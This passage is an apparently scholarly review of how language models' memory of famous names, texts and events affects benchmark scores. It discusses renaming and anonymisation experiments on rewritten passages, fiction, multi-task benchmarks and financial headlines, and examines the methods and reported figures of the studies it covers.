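One rewritten passage, apparently based on the article about France, describes a country called Velanthor, which was liberated in 1938 and has had its current system of government since 1949. When asked how many years separated the two events, OLMo 3 7B Instruct answered 9 instead of 11. It didn't copy the answer for the real France, which would be 14 because the country was liberated in 1944 and its Fifth Republic began in 1958.

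The published rates may understate how common copying was. Tighidet and colleagues describe their main rates as shares of all wrong answers, but the numbers better fit the average over questions that they use elsewhere. Claude's rate on extraction questions with new answers is 1.0%, but it made only 41 mistakes on them, so even one copied answer would be about 2.4% of the total. An average over 100 questions would be exactly 1.0% if all the mistakes on one question matched the original and no others did. Six of the nine models have exactly this rate, so the same question may be responsible each time, perhaps because it is faulty.

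If the reasoning rates are also averages, Claude's 2.0% could mean that anywhere from about 2% to 18% of its 325 mistakes were copies. Most of its mistakes would still not be copies, which is the paper's main point, but 18% would be hard to call negligible.

### Familiar names with new facts

Copying stayed rare even when Tighidet and colleagues kept the famous names and changed only the figures and dates. The copying rate on reasoning questions rose by only 0.5 to 1.0 percentage points across the four models and never exceeded 3.2%.

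Wang and Song's models may have taken the plumber from Winnipeg to be a namesake of Sheryl Crow. A full passage that keeps every name and changes only the figures is much harder to mistake for one about a namesake, yet models given such passages still seldom produced the remembered answer. The two studies tested different models, so this is only indirect evidence about Wang and Song's.

Partial replacement creates varying degrees of the same kind of conflict. Tighidet and colleagues tested seven models on passages in which a random share of the names and figures, from 10% to 90%, had been replaced according to the rules for each passage. A passage about the Apollo programme might keep Neil Armstrong but give his spacecraft an invented name. For six of the models, accuracy was lowest when 50–80% of the details were new and recovered by 0.4 to 0.9 points when all of them were. Claude's accuracy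 fell from 95.7% to 91.9% at 80% replacement and was 92.3% at full replacement. If unfamiliarity were the only problem, accuracy should have kept falling as the share rose.

Tighidet and colleagues link this dip to conflict between the text and what models have memorised about the remaining names. That is plausible, but they acknowledge that the recoveries may not be statistically reliable. Half-rewritten passages also read strangely, which might confuse even a model that had memorised nothing about the subject.

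To compare names with figures, the researchers changed one and kept the other, using the 400 questions whose answers stay the same. The table gives the change from the original passages in points, again with an asterisk where the interval excludes zero.

| Model | Only figures and dates changed | Only names changed | Everything changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B Instruct | −0.6 | −3.8* | −4.6* |
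| OLMo 3 7B Think | −0.8 | −1.3 | −2.8 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | −4.5* | −1.7 | −4.0* |

New names seem to have caused most of OLMo 3 7B Instruct's difficulty, and new figures most of Qwen's. The intervals are too wide to rule out an effect from the other change in either model. Still, a benchmark builder who hides only the names could miss an effect like Qwen's, and one who changes only the figures could miss an effect like OLMo's.

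### More time to reason

Longer reasoning raised accuracy but didn't remove the gap between original and rewritten passages. OLMo 3 7B Think writes out its reasoning before it answers, unlike OLMo 3 7B Instruct. On reasoning questions, Think scored 15.0 points higher than Instruct with the original passages and 12.6 points higher with the rewritten ones, so its gap was 2.4 points wider than Instruct's.

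GPT-OSS-20B's overall gap was 3.1 points at its low reasoning effort setting and 4.4 at both medium and high, but the differences between these gaps weren't significant. Accuracy was highest at medium effort for both kinds of passage. Extra reasoning didn't help more on the rewritten passages in these tests, though one might expect it to if those passages were just harder to follow.

### What the drop could mean

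Tighidet and colleagues conclude that direct recall is not the main cause of failure on the rewritten passages, and that familiarity must affect reasoning in some more complicated way. The first conclusion is well supported, despite the doubt about how they calculated the copying rates. But it is about wrong answers on the rewritten passages, and a benchmark builder needs to know how models got the right answers on the originals.

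The results don't rule out the possibility that a model answers the question about France from memory, then gets the Velanthor version wrong without copying anything.

The pattern across questions gives some support to the idea that recall helped models on the original passages. Every question about a rewritten passage involves the same strange names, but scores dropped consistently only on questions whose answers had changed. The answers themselves therefore seem to matter, possibly because models had remembered the original ones. However, a new answer may also be harder to produce, because the model has to reproduce an invented name or work with less convenient numbers. The questions with new answers also differ from those whose answers stayed the same, and may be more sensitive to any kind of change. This is a milder form of the problem that Tighidet and colleagues identified in *CofCA*.

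If recall had been helping, performance might be expected to drop most on passages with widely mentioned names. Tighidet and colleagues checked this for OLMo 3 7B Think by counting how often each passage's names appear in the model's training data. They found no clear relationship between these counts and the size of the drop (correlation −0.10, 95% interval −0.25 to 0.03). This is slight evidence against recall, but the test is crude because all the passages are about famous subjects and one very common name can strongly affect a passage's average.

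Unfamiliar words are another possible cause. The instructions for inventing names ruled out ordinary first names, surnames and place names, so one politician was called Tarvien Molquesp. Replacing Sheryl Crow with a name like that removes a famous person but also adds words that the model has probably never seen, whereas a name like Marian Tolfrey would mostly just remove the famous person. Yan and colleagues found with BERT that the form of the replacement can matter a great deal. *MemoReason* has no version with ordinary names of unknown people, so it can't separate the two effects. Strange words can't be the whole explanation, however, because Qwen3.5-35B did worse when only the figures and dates changed.

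The rewritten passages may also be harder for reasons unrelated to fame, as the maths problems in *GSM-Symbolic* may have been. Mirzadeh and colleagues chose numbers from ranges close to the originals, but Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, found that the new problems contained systematically larger numbers. They retested 20 of the models, accounting for the fact that 50 versions of one problem aren't independent, and found a significant change in only eight. In four of those, the change was no longer significant after they allowed for the size of the numbers.

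Another part of the same benchmark added an irrelevant remark to each problem, and scores fell sharply. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeated that test with newly written remarks. Removing the remarks that a reasonable reader might think relevant almost eliminated the drop for all three models, including GPT-4o, which the original study had also tested.

*MemoReason* avoids the statistical problem by resampling whole documents, but it too draws new figures from ranges around the old ones, which doesn't guarantee equally easy arithmetic. Real passages often give round numbers, for instance, and nothing in particular leads a solver to choose them. Some odd wording also survived the checks. The Velanthor passage describes the Sovereign Pact Stability Council as "a semi-presidential system", which makes sense for a republic but not for a council. Having people answer questions about both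 versions would show how much of the drop comes from such flaws, as it did for Longpre and colleagues' swapped answers.

The cause is unsettled, but the results still limit how much memory could have inflated a score. On extraction questions with new answers, which Claude couldn't have remembered, it made 41 mistakes in 1,000 attempts, so it scored about 96%, compared with about 99% on the originals. Unless the rewritten passages were easier to read than the real ones, which seems unlikely, memory added at most about 3 points to the original score, or about 7 at the upper end of the 95% interval. For OLMo 3 7B Think, the same reasoning gives a limit of about 9 points, or nearly 14 at the upper end.

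## Films, television and novels with the characters renamed

Researchers have also tested models' familiarity with fiction. Scripts and novels circulate widely online, along with summaries, quotations and fan discussion, so a model may have seen both a scene and a great deal of writing about it. In common tasks, the model must work out who is speaking, whom a pronoun refers to or what a character is like, much as it must find facts about a real person in an extraction benchmark. Separating memory of the text from general knowledge of the subject is even harder in fiction, because nearly everything people know about a character like Sherlock Holmes comes from the stories, while a real singer has a life outside any one document.

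### Restoring a missing name

In a name cloze test, a model reads a short passage with a character's name removed and must restore it. *Speak, Memory* (Chang, Cramer and colleagues, 2023) used 100 passages from each of 571 works of English-language fiction. Each passage was 40–60 tokens long and contained one character's name and no other names. In a passage from *Fifty Shades of Grey*, the narrator silently curses somebody for not giving her a biography of the man she is about to interview, and GPT-4 correctly answered "Kate". One of the researchers took the test without looking anything up and scored 0%. Always answering "Mary", the most common name, would score 0.6%.

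GPT-4 scored 98% on *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, 76% on the first Harry Potter novel and 62% on *Pride and Prejudice*, but only 3.3% on a group of 95 bestsellers. Its score on a book correlated with the number of Google results for sentences from that book, at 0.74 for books published before 1928 and 0.37 for later ones.

Zhang, Seminck and Amsili (2024), in *Remember to Forget*, repeated the test with open models, which averaged less than 1% on the English books. They also found that a model can score well without remembering the passage, by recognising Harry Potter from a word like "Muggles" or from the way Hagrid speaks, and then guessing the main character. In the English test, the main character was the right answer 29.48% of the time. ChatGPT seems to have guessed this way with *The Silmarillion*. It answered "Aragorn" four times, always wrongly, and never answered "Melkor",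 which was correct eight times.

A high score therefore shows that a model knows the book, but not that it has memorised the wording. The difference matters in a copyright dispute but much less for an extraction benchmark, because either kind of memory can raise a model's score on it.

A low score is also hard to interpret. In *Evaluating LLMs for Quotation Attribution in Literary Texts*, Michel, Epure and colleagues (2024) gave a name cloze test to Llama 3 8B, a small open model. It scored zero on 13 of 28 novels, including *The Picture of Dorian Gray*, on which GPT-4 had scored 42%. The researchers doubted that the model knew nothing about such famous books and designed a different test.

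Chang and colleagues also tested whether familiarity with a book helps GPT-4 with other tasks. They gave it 250-word passages and asked when the book was first published. Its average error was 0.6 years for the 10% of books with the highest name cloze scores and 14.5 years for the 10% with the lowest. They then asked how much time passes within the same passages. The correlation with human estimates was 0.50 for the most familiar 10% and 0.27 for the least familiar 10%, a difference that could be due to chance. For the most and least familiar 20%, the correlations were almost the same (0.47 and 0.46).

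A model that recognises the book can recall its publication year. How much time passes varies between passages, so the model has to work it out by reading. Familiarity clearly helped with the publication year, but there is little evidence that it helped with judging how much time passes.

### Six tasks with new names

In *Beyond Math*, Jiang and Ferraro (2024) renamed characters in six existing benchmarks and tested GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek V3. They tried placeholders such as P0, other English names such as Andrew, and Chinese names such as Bojing. The table gives the scores with the original names and with Chinese names. The benchmarks use different measures, so the scores are comparable only within a row.

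| Task | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the speakers in a television scene | 78.2 → 32.0 | 61.4 → 31.9 | 60.8 → 29.7 |
| Find mentions of the culprit in *CSI* | 50.1 → 32.9 | 48.3 → 34.7 | 45.1 → 29.8 |
| Summarise a television episode | 37.5 → 28.7 | 40.1 → 25.9 | 35.6 → 19.3 |
| Link mentions of the same film character | 58.3 → 49.6 | 56.7 → 48.3 | 47.4 → 34.6 |
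| Choose a character's personality trait | 56.0 → 52.0 | 62.0 → 46.0 | 44.0 → 40.0 |
| Answer questions about a *Friends* scene | 44.3 → 38.6 | 45.7 → 42.9 | 42.8 → 39.4 |

All 18 scores fell. The largest drop was 46.2 points, or 59% of the original score, for GPT-4o on naming speakers. The paper's abstract gives the maximum drop as 45.2% and its introduction gives 45.8%, but neither figure matches the results.

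Jiang and Ferraro suggest that tasks about actions depend more on memory than tasks about motives. It may matter more whether the text contains the answer. The *Friends* questions are the closest to structured extraction, because the model has to find the answer in the dialogue. Scores on them fell by only 2.8 to 5.7 points. A model usually has to know the cast to name an unlabelled speaker. Someone who has watched *Friends* might recognise a joke as Chandler's, but can't attribute it to "Jingjing" unless something connects that name to the joke.

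Jiang and Ferraro supplied short character descriptions, such as "witty and self-deprecating" for Chandler, but these made little difference. With the new names, all three models scored around 30%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The 46-point drop shows that GPT-4o needed its knowledge of the characters for this task, but it is a poor estimate of how much memory would inflate scores on a task where the text states the answer.

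This explanation also fits the *CSI* results, since a model that has memorised the episode can identify the culprit. It fits the film task less well, because scores fell by 8.4 to 12.8 points even though linking mentions of a character requires only the script.

Some of the other drops may have simpler causes. The summary scores measure how many words a summary shares with a reference summary, so a summary full of Chinese names loses points unless the reference uses them too. Every personality score is an even whole number, which suggests a sample of about 50 questions. If so, the 4-point drops for GPT-4o and DeepSeek amount to two questions each.

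Jiang and Ferraro also kept the original names and changed the instructions for naming speakers. GPT-4o scored 78.2% with ordinary instructions and about 77.5% when told to rely on direct recall. It scored about 70% when told to reason from relationships, events and personality without recalling who said each line. Jiang and Ferraro conclude that the models normally rely on memory. The drop to 70% is some evidence that recall was helping, but researchers can't verify that a model follows instructions about how to reach its answer.

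### Are Chinese names a fair replacement?

To check whether renaming disrupted memory, Jiang and Ferraro asked the models to identify the source of 200 passages, five from each of 40 series, films and novels. The passages averaged about 312 words. For all three models, Chinese names reduced accuracy at identifying sources more than placeholders or English names did. Accuracy at naming speakers also fell as the changes made the sources harder to recognise. We would expect this if the models had been relying on memory, but both scores could also fall if the new names made the text confusing.

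Three people then answered 100 questions, first with the original names and then with the new ones. The paper's main text reports that accuracy changed by at most 2.2 points, but its appendix lists changes of +0.9, −2.7 and −7.2 points. Neither set of figures fits a test of 100 questions marked right or wrong, in which every change would be a whole number of points. The 7.2-point drop was for the only participant who already knew the series, so that person may also have relied on memory. Because everyone saw the renamed version second, practice could have hidden some of the added difficulty.

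The participants didn't mark any question as unsolvable. In a further 300 judgements, they never found that the new names had changed the correct answer or made it ambiguous. This is reasonable evidence that the questions still made sense to people, who can treat "Bojing" as an arbitrary label. But a model has learned which words usually appear near a name, and an American sitcom full of Chinese names is an unusual text.

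Some of the replacements could also confuse a careful reader. Jiang and Ferraro describe the Chinese names as matching the characters' genders, but their published list for *Friends* swaps the genders, so Monica becomes Bojing, a man's name. The list for *The Count of Monte Cristo* gives different new names to "the Count", "Monte Cristo" and "Dantès", which all refer to the same man. Only the main characters were renamed, so the texts mixed Chinese names with the original names of minor characters.

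A better test would put the same Chinese names into an English script that wasn't in the models' training data. The models would have no memorised information about its characters, so any drop in performance after the renaming would show how much difficulty the names add.

### Other tests with novels and television

Michel and colleagues studied a version of speaker naming that gave the model much more information. They gave Llama 3 8B long sections of a novel and a list of its characters, and asked who said each quotation. It was right 90.6% of the time on 22 novels and 88.5% of the time on six others, whose gold labels came out after the model's knowledge cutoff. The similar scores suggest that it hadn't simply memorised the labels, but it could still have remembered the novels, which were all much older.

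They therefore labelled a novel published after the cutoff, and Llama scored 97.9% on it. The new novel was much easier than the older ones, though, so this score doesn't prove that Llama could do without memory. BookNLP+, an older system trained specifically for this task, scored about 79% on the older novels and 98.5% on the new one. Llama led it by 9 to 12 points on the older novels but trailed it by 0.6 points on the new one. Memory of the older novels could explain that reversal, but so could the lack of room for improvement on such an easy novel.

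Michel and colleagues replaced the speaker's name in a passage with one that appears nowhere in the book, but kept the book's title and author in the prompt. If the model answers with the new name, it has followed the passage, and if it gives the original name, it has used memory. Overall accuracy was noticeably higher for novels with more answers from the passage (correlation 0.52), but not for novels with more answers from memory (0.09). They conclude that memory is not the main reason for Llama's success. But the altered passage contradicts what the model has memorised, so the test has the same weakness as Wang and Song's contradicting texts.

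Peng and Chen (2026), in *Rethinking Role-Playing Evaluation*, asked models to play famous characters from a written profile, and replaced the character's name with a neutral marker. Another model rated the consistency of each performance from 1 to 5. GPT-4o's average fell from 2.88 to 2.79 and Gemini 2.0 Flash's from 3.25 to 3.23, while Llama 3.1 405B's stayed at 2.91. Only GPT-4o's fall was statistically reliable. Peng and Chen take the results as confirmation that names give models extra help, but they left other characters' names in place. A model could still easily recognise Harry Potter from a profile that names Ron and Hermione as his friends, so the test may have missed much of the effect.

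Renaming can still affect newer models. *Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers* (Kang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models understand veiled insults in *Empresses in the Palace*, a Chinese television drama, with questions such as what a speaker really means or what a listener privately concludes. On 508 questions, two sets of new names lowered the average score of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max from 67.9% to 58.2%. A much smaller model that the researchers had trained on expert commentary about the drama scored 63.4% with the original names and 64.1% with the new ones.

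The smaller model's steady score suggests that the renamed scenes still contained enough information to answer most of the questions, so faulty editing is a less likely cause of the drop in Qwen3.8-Max's score. A plausible cause is that the new names made it harder for the model to recall other people's interpretations of the drama. The gold labels came from a public video series that analyses the drama line by line, and a model could have learned what a famous remark means from similar discussions.

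### Recognising a novel without its names

In *OWL*, Srivastava, Korukluoglu and colleagues (2025) measured how much names help models recognise a text. They asked models for the title and author of short passages from 20 well-known novels. Some passages contained one character's name, and the researchers tested these both with the name and with a marker in its place. Others had no character names to begin with.

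The passages came in English, in published Spanish, Turkish and Vietnamese translations, and in new machine translations into six languages for which the researchers found no published version. The table gives the percentage of passages that models identified correctly, on average and for Llama 3.1 70B.

| Text | Average, name present | Average, name hidden | Llama, name present | Llama, name hidden | Llama, no name originally |
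|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English original | 63.8 | 33.6 | 76.2 | 43.8 | 48.0 |
| Published translations | 47.2 | 13.3 | 47.1 | 17.5 | 17.7 |
| New machine translations | 36.5 | 6.7 | 46.2 | 8.4 | 9.2 |

Hiding a single name removed almost half of the correct identifications in English and more than 80% in the new translations. Disruption to the sentence from the marker that replaces the name explains little of this, because intact passages without names were about as hard to recognise. The paper's abstract calls the effect of such changes modest, which is true only of its example of shuffling the words, which lowered accuracy by about 7 points in the published translations.

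Still, models identified a third of the English passages without the name, although these averaged only about 65 tokens. Guessing can't explain this, since they identified almost none of the passages from books published in 2024. Results varied greatly by book. For passages from *Alice* that never contained a character's name, each of the nine models identified the book at least 83% of the time. For *The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas*, scores ranged from 0% to 43%.

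English passages of 100 tokens or more were also about 18 points easier to identify than those under 50. Most extraction benchmarks use much longer documents, so removing the names from a famous text may hide its source less well than these averages suggest.

A model can recognise a book without recalling every detail in it. GPT-4o identified 92.3% of the English passages when the name was present, but when the name was hidden, it could restore the name in only 38.6%. If a model recognises a renamed text, a benchmark builder would still need to test whether it can recall the facts the form asks for.

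## What anonymisation removes besides identity

A model that does worse on an anonymised text may have lost the cue to something it remembered, or it may have lost information it needed. Suppose a biography says that its subject joined an airline in the year the Berlin Wall fell. An informed reader can work out that this was 1989, but not once a placeholder replaces "the Berlin Wall". A model that then leaves the start date blank has read the text correctly. If the benchmark still lists 1989 as the correct answer, the blank is scored as an error, just as it would be if the model had known the start date only from its training and had lost the cue to it.

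Names can also mislead a model, in which case hiding them raises its score. The difference between the two scores therefore has at least three parts:

original score − anonymised score = help from recall + information loss − harm from distraction

Information loss here includes any difficulty the placeholders cause. A ten-point drop could come entirely from recall or entirely from information loss. It could also be a twelve-point drop from information loss, partly offset by two points gained by removing misleading names.

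### Eleven benchmarks with the details hidden

Deußer and colleagues measured this difference for five 2024-generation models, using 6,210 questions from eleven benchmarks. Their tool replaced names, places, products and amounts with numbered placeholders. The table gives scores out of 100 on the original and anonymised questions for five of the benchmarks, followed by the average change in points.

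| Benchmark | GPT-4o mini | Qwen2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 27B | Teuken 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RGB (questions about retrieved documents) | 80 → 32 | 82 → 38 | 69 → 34 | 63 → 39 | 53 → 31 |
| MMLU-Pro (academic knowledge) | 63 → 55 | 71 → 61 | 47 → 42 | 55 → 49 | 21 → 18 |
| MedQA (medical exams) | 88 → 83 | 87 → 83 | 91 → 88 | 94 → 87 | 37 → 34 |
| MuSR (reasoning about stories) | 70 → 70 | 75 → 73 | 63 → 62 | 62 → 59 | 52 → 54 |
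| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 61 → 60 | 69 → 74 | 70 → 78 | 67 → 68 | 45 → 51 |
| Average change, all eleven | −6.8 | −6.9 | −5.2 | −4.3 | −2.3 |
| Average change without RGB | −2.7 | −3.2 | −2.2 | −2.3 | −0.3 |

RGB is the closest of these to structured extraction, because the model has to find an answer in documents while ignoring irrelevant ones. It also shows by far the largest falls, of 22 to 48 points. (The paper's text gives two other ranges, neither of which quite matches its scores.) The models may have been answering from memory, but the experiment doesn't separate recall from the other explanations.

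The number of different placeholders could be part of the problem. An average RGB question comes with 79 mentions of 35 different names, dates and other details. MuSR's stories average 67 mentions but only about nine different details, and anonymisation barely affected scores on them. A model working on RGB must distinguish between many more placeholders, and if it rewrites one in its answer, the program may fail to restore the original name. But across all eleven benchmarks, Deußer and colleagues found no significant correlation between the size of the fall in scores and the number of details or the length of the text.

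Some of the examples are clear cases of information loss. One question gives yesterday's and today's dollar price of a euro and asks what has happened to the currencies. With both prices hidden, nobody could tell whether the euro had risen or fallen. Recall can't have helped GPT-4o mini answer the original question, since the prices were all it needed.

A gain after anonymisation can be just as misleading. In one MedQA question, the tool mistook three of the four answer options for product names and hid them. The model chose A, the only option it could still read, and received the point. Deußer and colleagues call this a coincidental improvement, but they list the correct answer as C, so the point looks like a scoring error.

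On TruthfulQA, four models improved and GPT-4o mini dropped by a point, although the paper's text says that all five held steady or improved. Deußer and colleagues suggest that names in these questions trigger false associations, so hiding them helps. This distraction effect is a reasonable guess for Llama, whose gain of 8 points amounts to 40 of the 500 questions, but less so for Gemma, which gained only about five questions. In the example they publish from this benchmark, hiding the name made the answer worse. The model correctly named the United Kingdom when asked which country in Europe has the most Nobel laureates in science, but replied with a made-up marker for a country name when "LOC-4" replaced "Europe".

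### Do bigger falls mean more reliance on names?

Deußer and colleagues conclude that more capable models rely more heavily on names, because GPT-4o mini and Qwen2.5 72B lost the most on average. The bottom rows of the table suggest that much of this difference comes from RGB. Without RGB, four of the five models lost between 2.2 and 3.2 points, and so small a spread is weak evidence for the conclusion. On RGB, all five models scored between 31 and 39 after anonymisation, so those with the highest original scores generally lost the most.

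Teuken, the weakest model, looks robust partly because its scores were already low. It scored at or near zero on two of the benchmarks, with or without the names. On MMLU-Pro it lost 3 points while Qwen lost 10, but both lost roughly a seventh of their original score.

Even if anonymisation really lowers stronger models' scores more than weaker ones', that wouldn't show that the stronger models had memorised more. A good reader uses names to connect sentences and to infer that a company based in Oslo probably reports in kroner. Hiding the names therefore hurts a good reader more than a poor one who never made those connections.

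The comparison of different placeholders is more solid. GPT-4o mini's MuSR score dropped sharply when every name became the same label or blank, but only slightly with numbered placeholders, which hide the same names, so the large drop can't come from lost recall. The smaller differences are less reliable, because the same model's score on the original MuSR questions is 0.73 in this comparison and 0.70 in the main results. A gap of three points could therefore arise without any change to the text. Warning the model that the prompt had been anonymised made no consistent difference on the three benchmarks where Deußer and colleagues tried it.

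### Trading on headlines without company names

Finance offers a better measure because researchers can compare a model's interpretation of a document with what happened afterwards. In a common experiment, a model classifies a news headline as good or bad for a company, and researchers check whether the share price then rose or fell. If the headline is older than the model's knowledge cutoff (the date after which its training data contains little or nothing), the model may have already learned what the price did. Finance researchers call this look-ahead bias.

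Glasserman and Lin (2023), in *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*, tested how much anonymisation helps. They gave GPT-3.5, whose training data ended in September 2021, headlines from January 2015 to December 2022. For each headline, the model answered "yes" if the news was good, "no" if it was bad, or "unknown". A simulated investor bought shares after a "yes", bet against them after a "no", and closed each position within about a day.

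The researchers then ran everything again with the company's name replaced by "Blahblahblah". They also replaced its abbreviation and the names of up to 20 of its products, so a headline about Microsoft lost the word "Xbox" too. They used two collections of headlines, one from web searches covering 6,723 companies and one from the news agency Thomson Reuters covering 678 large companies. The table gives the average daily return in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). The last column gives the probability of a gap at least that large if hiding the name made no difference.

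| Headlines | Original | Company hidden | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web, within the training period | 25.08 | 30.97 | 0.066 |
| Thomson Reuters, within the training period | 10.74 | 13.84 | 0.017 |
| Web, after it | 16.32 | 11.09 | 0.23 |
| Thomson Reuters, after it | 6.07 | 12.23 | 0.064 |

Hiding the company's name improved the results in the period where memory should have helped most. The Thomson Reuters gain was 3.10 points, though the paper's text gives 4.37 because it mistakenly subtracts the standard deviations. Glasserman and Lin reason that knowing the next day's price can only help an investor, so something else about the name must have hurt the results. They call this the distraction effect, meaning that the model's general knowledge of a company interferes with its judgement of the text.

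One example is a headline announcing that the drug company Pfizer would buy its rival Allergan for $160 billion. GPT-3.5 classed this as bad news for Allergan, but as good news when Allergan's name was replaced with "Blahblahblah". Allergan's shares rose 6% immediately. Six months later the deal collapsed and the shares fell 15%. GPT-3.5 may have memorised the collapse and judged the announcement in light of it.

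If so, the harm came from memory as well. Glasserman and Lin count only knowledge of the immediate price movement as look-ahead bias. They class all other effects of a name as distraction, including those that come from knowledge of later events. They note that the distraction effect mostly loses statistical significance after the training period, which suggests that much of it comes from knowing what happened later. It also includes any legitimate help the name gives, so it is a net figure.

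The evidence on how distraction works is mixed. Glasserman and Lin describe GPT-3.5 as overconfident when it sees a name. For 5.2% of the Thomson Reuters headlines from the training period, it gave a correct verdict with the name visible but was neutral with the name hidden. For another 5.0%, it gave a wrong verdict with the name visible and was neutral with it hidden. The extra verdicts were therefore right only slightly more often than wrong, which fits their account.

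The web headlines don't fit it as well. When the model was wrong with the name and neutral without it, the average loss was 242 basis points. When it was neutral with the name and wrong without it, the average loss was 97. Glasserman and Lin stress this difference, but the second case was 12 times as common, so its total loss was greater.

Company size gives some further support. In the period covered by GPT-3.5's training data, the companies it recommended buying had an average market value of $35 billion and those it recommended betting against averaged $42 billion, compared with $18 billion for the rest. The same pattern appeared after that period, when the outcomes couldn't have been in the training data. The model seems more likely to give a verdict on a company that its training data covered well, although headlines about large companies may also contain clearer news.

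A model's score on an extraction benchmark could stay steady after anonymisation because two large effects cancel out. The model might lose answers it had remembered but also stop making mistakes that the famous name had caused.

### An upper limit on bias

Replacing names leaves many other clues to a company's identity in a text. Engelberg, Manela, Mullins and colleagues (2025) try to remove them all with a procedure they call entity neutering. A language model hides the identifying terms and paraphrases the text, and an independent model then tries to name the company. The cycle repeats until the second model fails. After the procedure was applied to more than 500,000 financial news articles, models identified the company no more often than by chance.

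For articles that models couldn't identify, judgements of the original and the neutered text agreed more than 90% of the time and predicted share prices about equally well. Engelberg and colleagues treat the remaining difference in predictive power as an upper limit on look-ahead bias, because some of it may come from information lost in rewriting rather than from recall.

In the formula above, the difference is recall plus information loss minus distraction, so it is an upper limit on recall only if distraction is no larger than information loss. In Glasserman and Lin's results for the training period, the difference was negative. Recall can't be negative, so distraction must have been larger than information loss. Engelberg and colleagues used later models and removed much more from each text, so their data may satisfy the condition, but the limit doesn't hold in general.

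An upper limit also does not establish how much of the difference is bias. If a model scores ten points lower when the details are hidden, recall could account for all ten points, some of them or none.

### Predictions about events the model can't know

A later study of credit ratings tackled this by choosing documents for which recall is impossible. Its main documents were 2,488 earnings calls, in which a company's managers discuss its results with investors. All took place between November 2023 and December 2024, after the October 2023 knowledge cutoff of the model that read them, GPT-4o mini. The model estimated the probability that the rating agency S&P would downgrade the company's credit rating within a year, and the researchers compared its estimates with what S&P did. (Other post-cutoff tests belong with the checks that leave names in place.)

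GPT-4o mini couldn't have learned the outcomes in training, so if it predicted them less accurately from anonymised calls, the reason can't be that anonymisation stopped it from recalling them. The researchers anonymised the calls in two ways. One used spaCy, a name-finding tool, to replace names, places, figures and dates with numbered placeholders. The other repeatedly masked and paraphrased the text, following Engelberg and colleagues.

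With the original calls, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with a 6.1-point higher probability of a downgrade. The difference was 4.7 points with spaCy's placeholders and 4.9 points with the repeated method. The two methods weakened the association by about the same amount, although they differ greatly in how often a model can still recognise the company. If hiding the company's identity had caused the weakening, the more thorough method should have weakened the association more.

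The researchers describe the relationship between the two scores with a simple equation:

*A* = *ρR* + *u*

*R* and *A* are the scores from the original and anonymised calls, each rescaled to mean zero and standard deviation one. Their correlation is *ρ*, and *u* is the part of *A* that is uncorrelated with *R*. The key assumption is that *u* is unrelated to future downgrades, so the anonymised score is a scaled-down copy of the original plus noise.

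If *β* is the slope of downgrades on the original score, the slope on the anonymised score must be *ρβ*, because *u* contributes nothing. The share of the variation in downgrades that the score explains falls to *ρ*² times its original value. If a statistical model uses both scores, the anonymised one should add nothing.

This last prediction held up well. With both scores in the model, the original score had a slope of 7.3 points and the anonymised score had a slope of −1.2, which is indistinguishable from zero. The loss was larger than predicted, however. The correlation of 0.907 implies a fall of about 9%, but the slope fell by 23% with spaCy's placeholders and 20% with the repeated method. The predicted and measured falls needn't match exactly, since the analysis also adjusts for each company's finances and industry.

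The same researchers tested other documents and outcomes. The slopes in the table are in percentage points per standard deviation of the model's score. The placeholders from spaCy hide the details.

| Document and outcome | Original | Anonymised | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings call, downgrade within a year | 6.1 | 4.7 | 23% |
| Earnings call, immediate share-price reaction | 2.49 | 2.33 | 6% |
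| News headline, share-price reaction | 0.439 | 0.432 | 2% |

The loss is very small for headlines, even though placeholders replaced 38% of their text, compared with 19% of the earnings calls. The share of text replaced is therefore a poor measure of the loss. A verb such as "soars" may be enough to judge whether a headline is good news, but judging credit risk depends on knowing how large the debts are.

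For both share-price tasks, the anonymised score added some information to the original, so the assumption about *u* failed there. Removing distracting names could explain this, as Glasserman and Lin would expect. A more ordinary explanation is that each score contains random error, which averaging the two usually reduces.

### Could recall explain some of it after all?

The researchers also tested directly for recall by adding calls from the year before the cutoff. If the model remembered downgrades, its score should have predicted them better in that year than afterwards. The slope was 0.5 points lower before the cutoff, and the difference was far from statistically significant.

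This is weak evidence that recall was absent. The 95% interval for the change runs from roughly −4 to +3 points, so recall could have added as much as half of the 6.1-point slope without being detected. Many of the year-long prediction windows also extended past the cutoff, into a period the model's training data did not cover. Repeating the test with three-month windows reduced that overlap and again showed no sign of recall. Both versions assume that calls and downgrades are related in the same way before and after the cutoff. That assumption probably failed for share prices, because the model's judgements were significantly worse at predicting returns before the cutoff than after it, which neither recall nor its absence would explain. The researchers therefore drew no conclusion from the share-price comparison.

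Other work does find recall. In *A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2026), Gao, Jiang and Yan gave a model only a company's name and a date, and asked whether the share price had gone up or down. For Kodak on 29 July 2020, the model gave "up" a probability of about 0.9999. They then tested whether the model's judgements of news predicted returns better when it was more confident in such answers. According to a conference *Discussion* of the paper in May 2026, a one-standard-deviation increase in this confidence strengthened the link between judgement and return by about 32%. The figure was 12% for predictions of companies' investment spending from earnings calls. Both effects disappeared after the model's training cutoff.

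These results are compatible with the null result for credit ratings. The press covered Kodak's surge widely, and few downgrades attract as much attention. How much a model recalls depends on the fact, so a benchmark builder can't assume that a finding about occupations will hold for dates of birth.

### Which details carried the information

To find out what the placeholders had destroyed, the credit-rating researchers restored one type of detail at a time and kept the others hidden.

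| Details left visible | Slope, in points |
|---|---|
| All (original call) | 6.1 |
| Figures, amounts and dates only | 5.8 |
| People, organisations and nationalities only | 5.8 |
| Products, events, laws and similar only | 5.1 |
| Places only | 4.9 |
| None | 4.7 |

The figures alone recovered 1.1 of the 1.4 points of lost signal, and so did the names of people and organisations. The two must therefore overlap a good deal, which makes sense if the model can judge a company's size from either its revenue or its name. Figures and organisations are also the most common details in these calls, which gives them more chances to affect the result.

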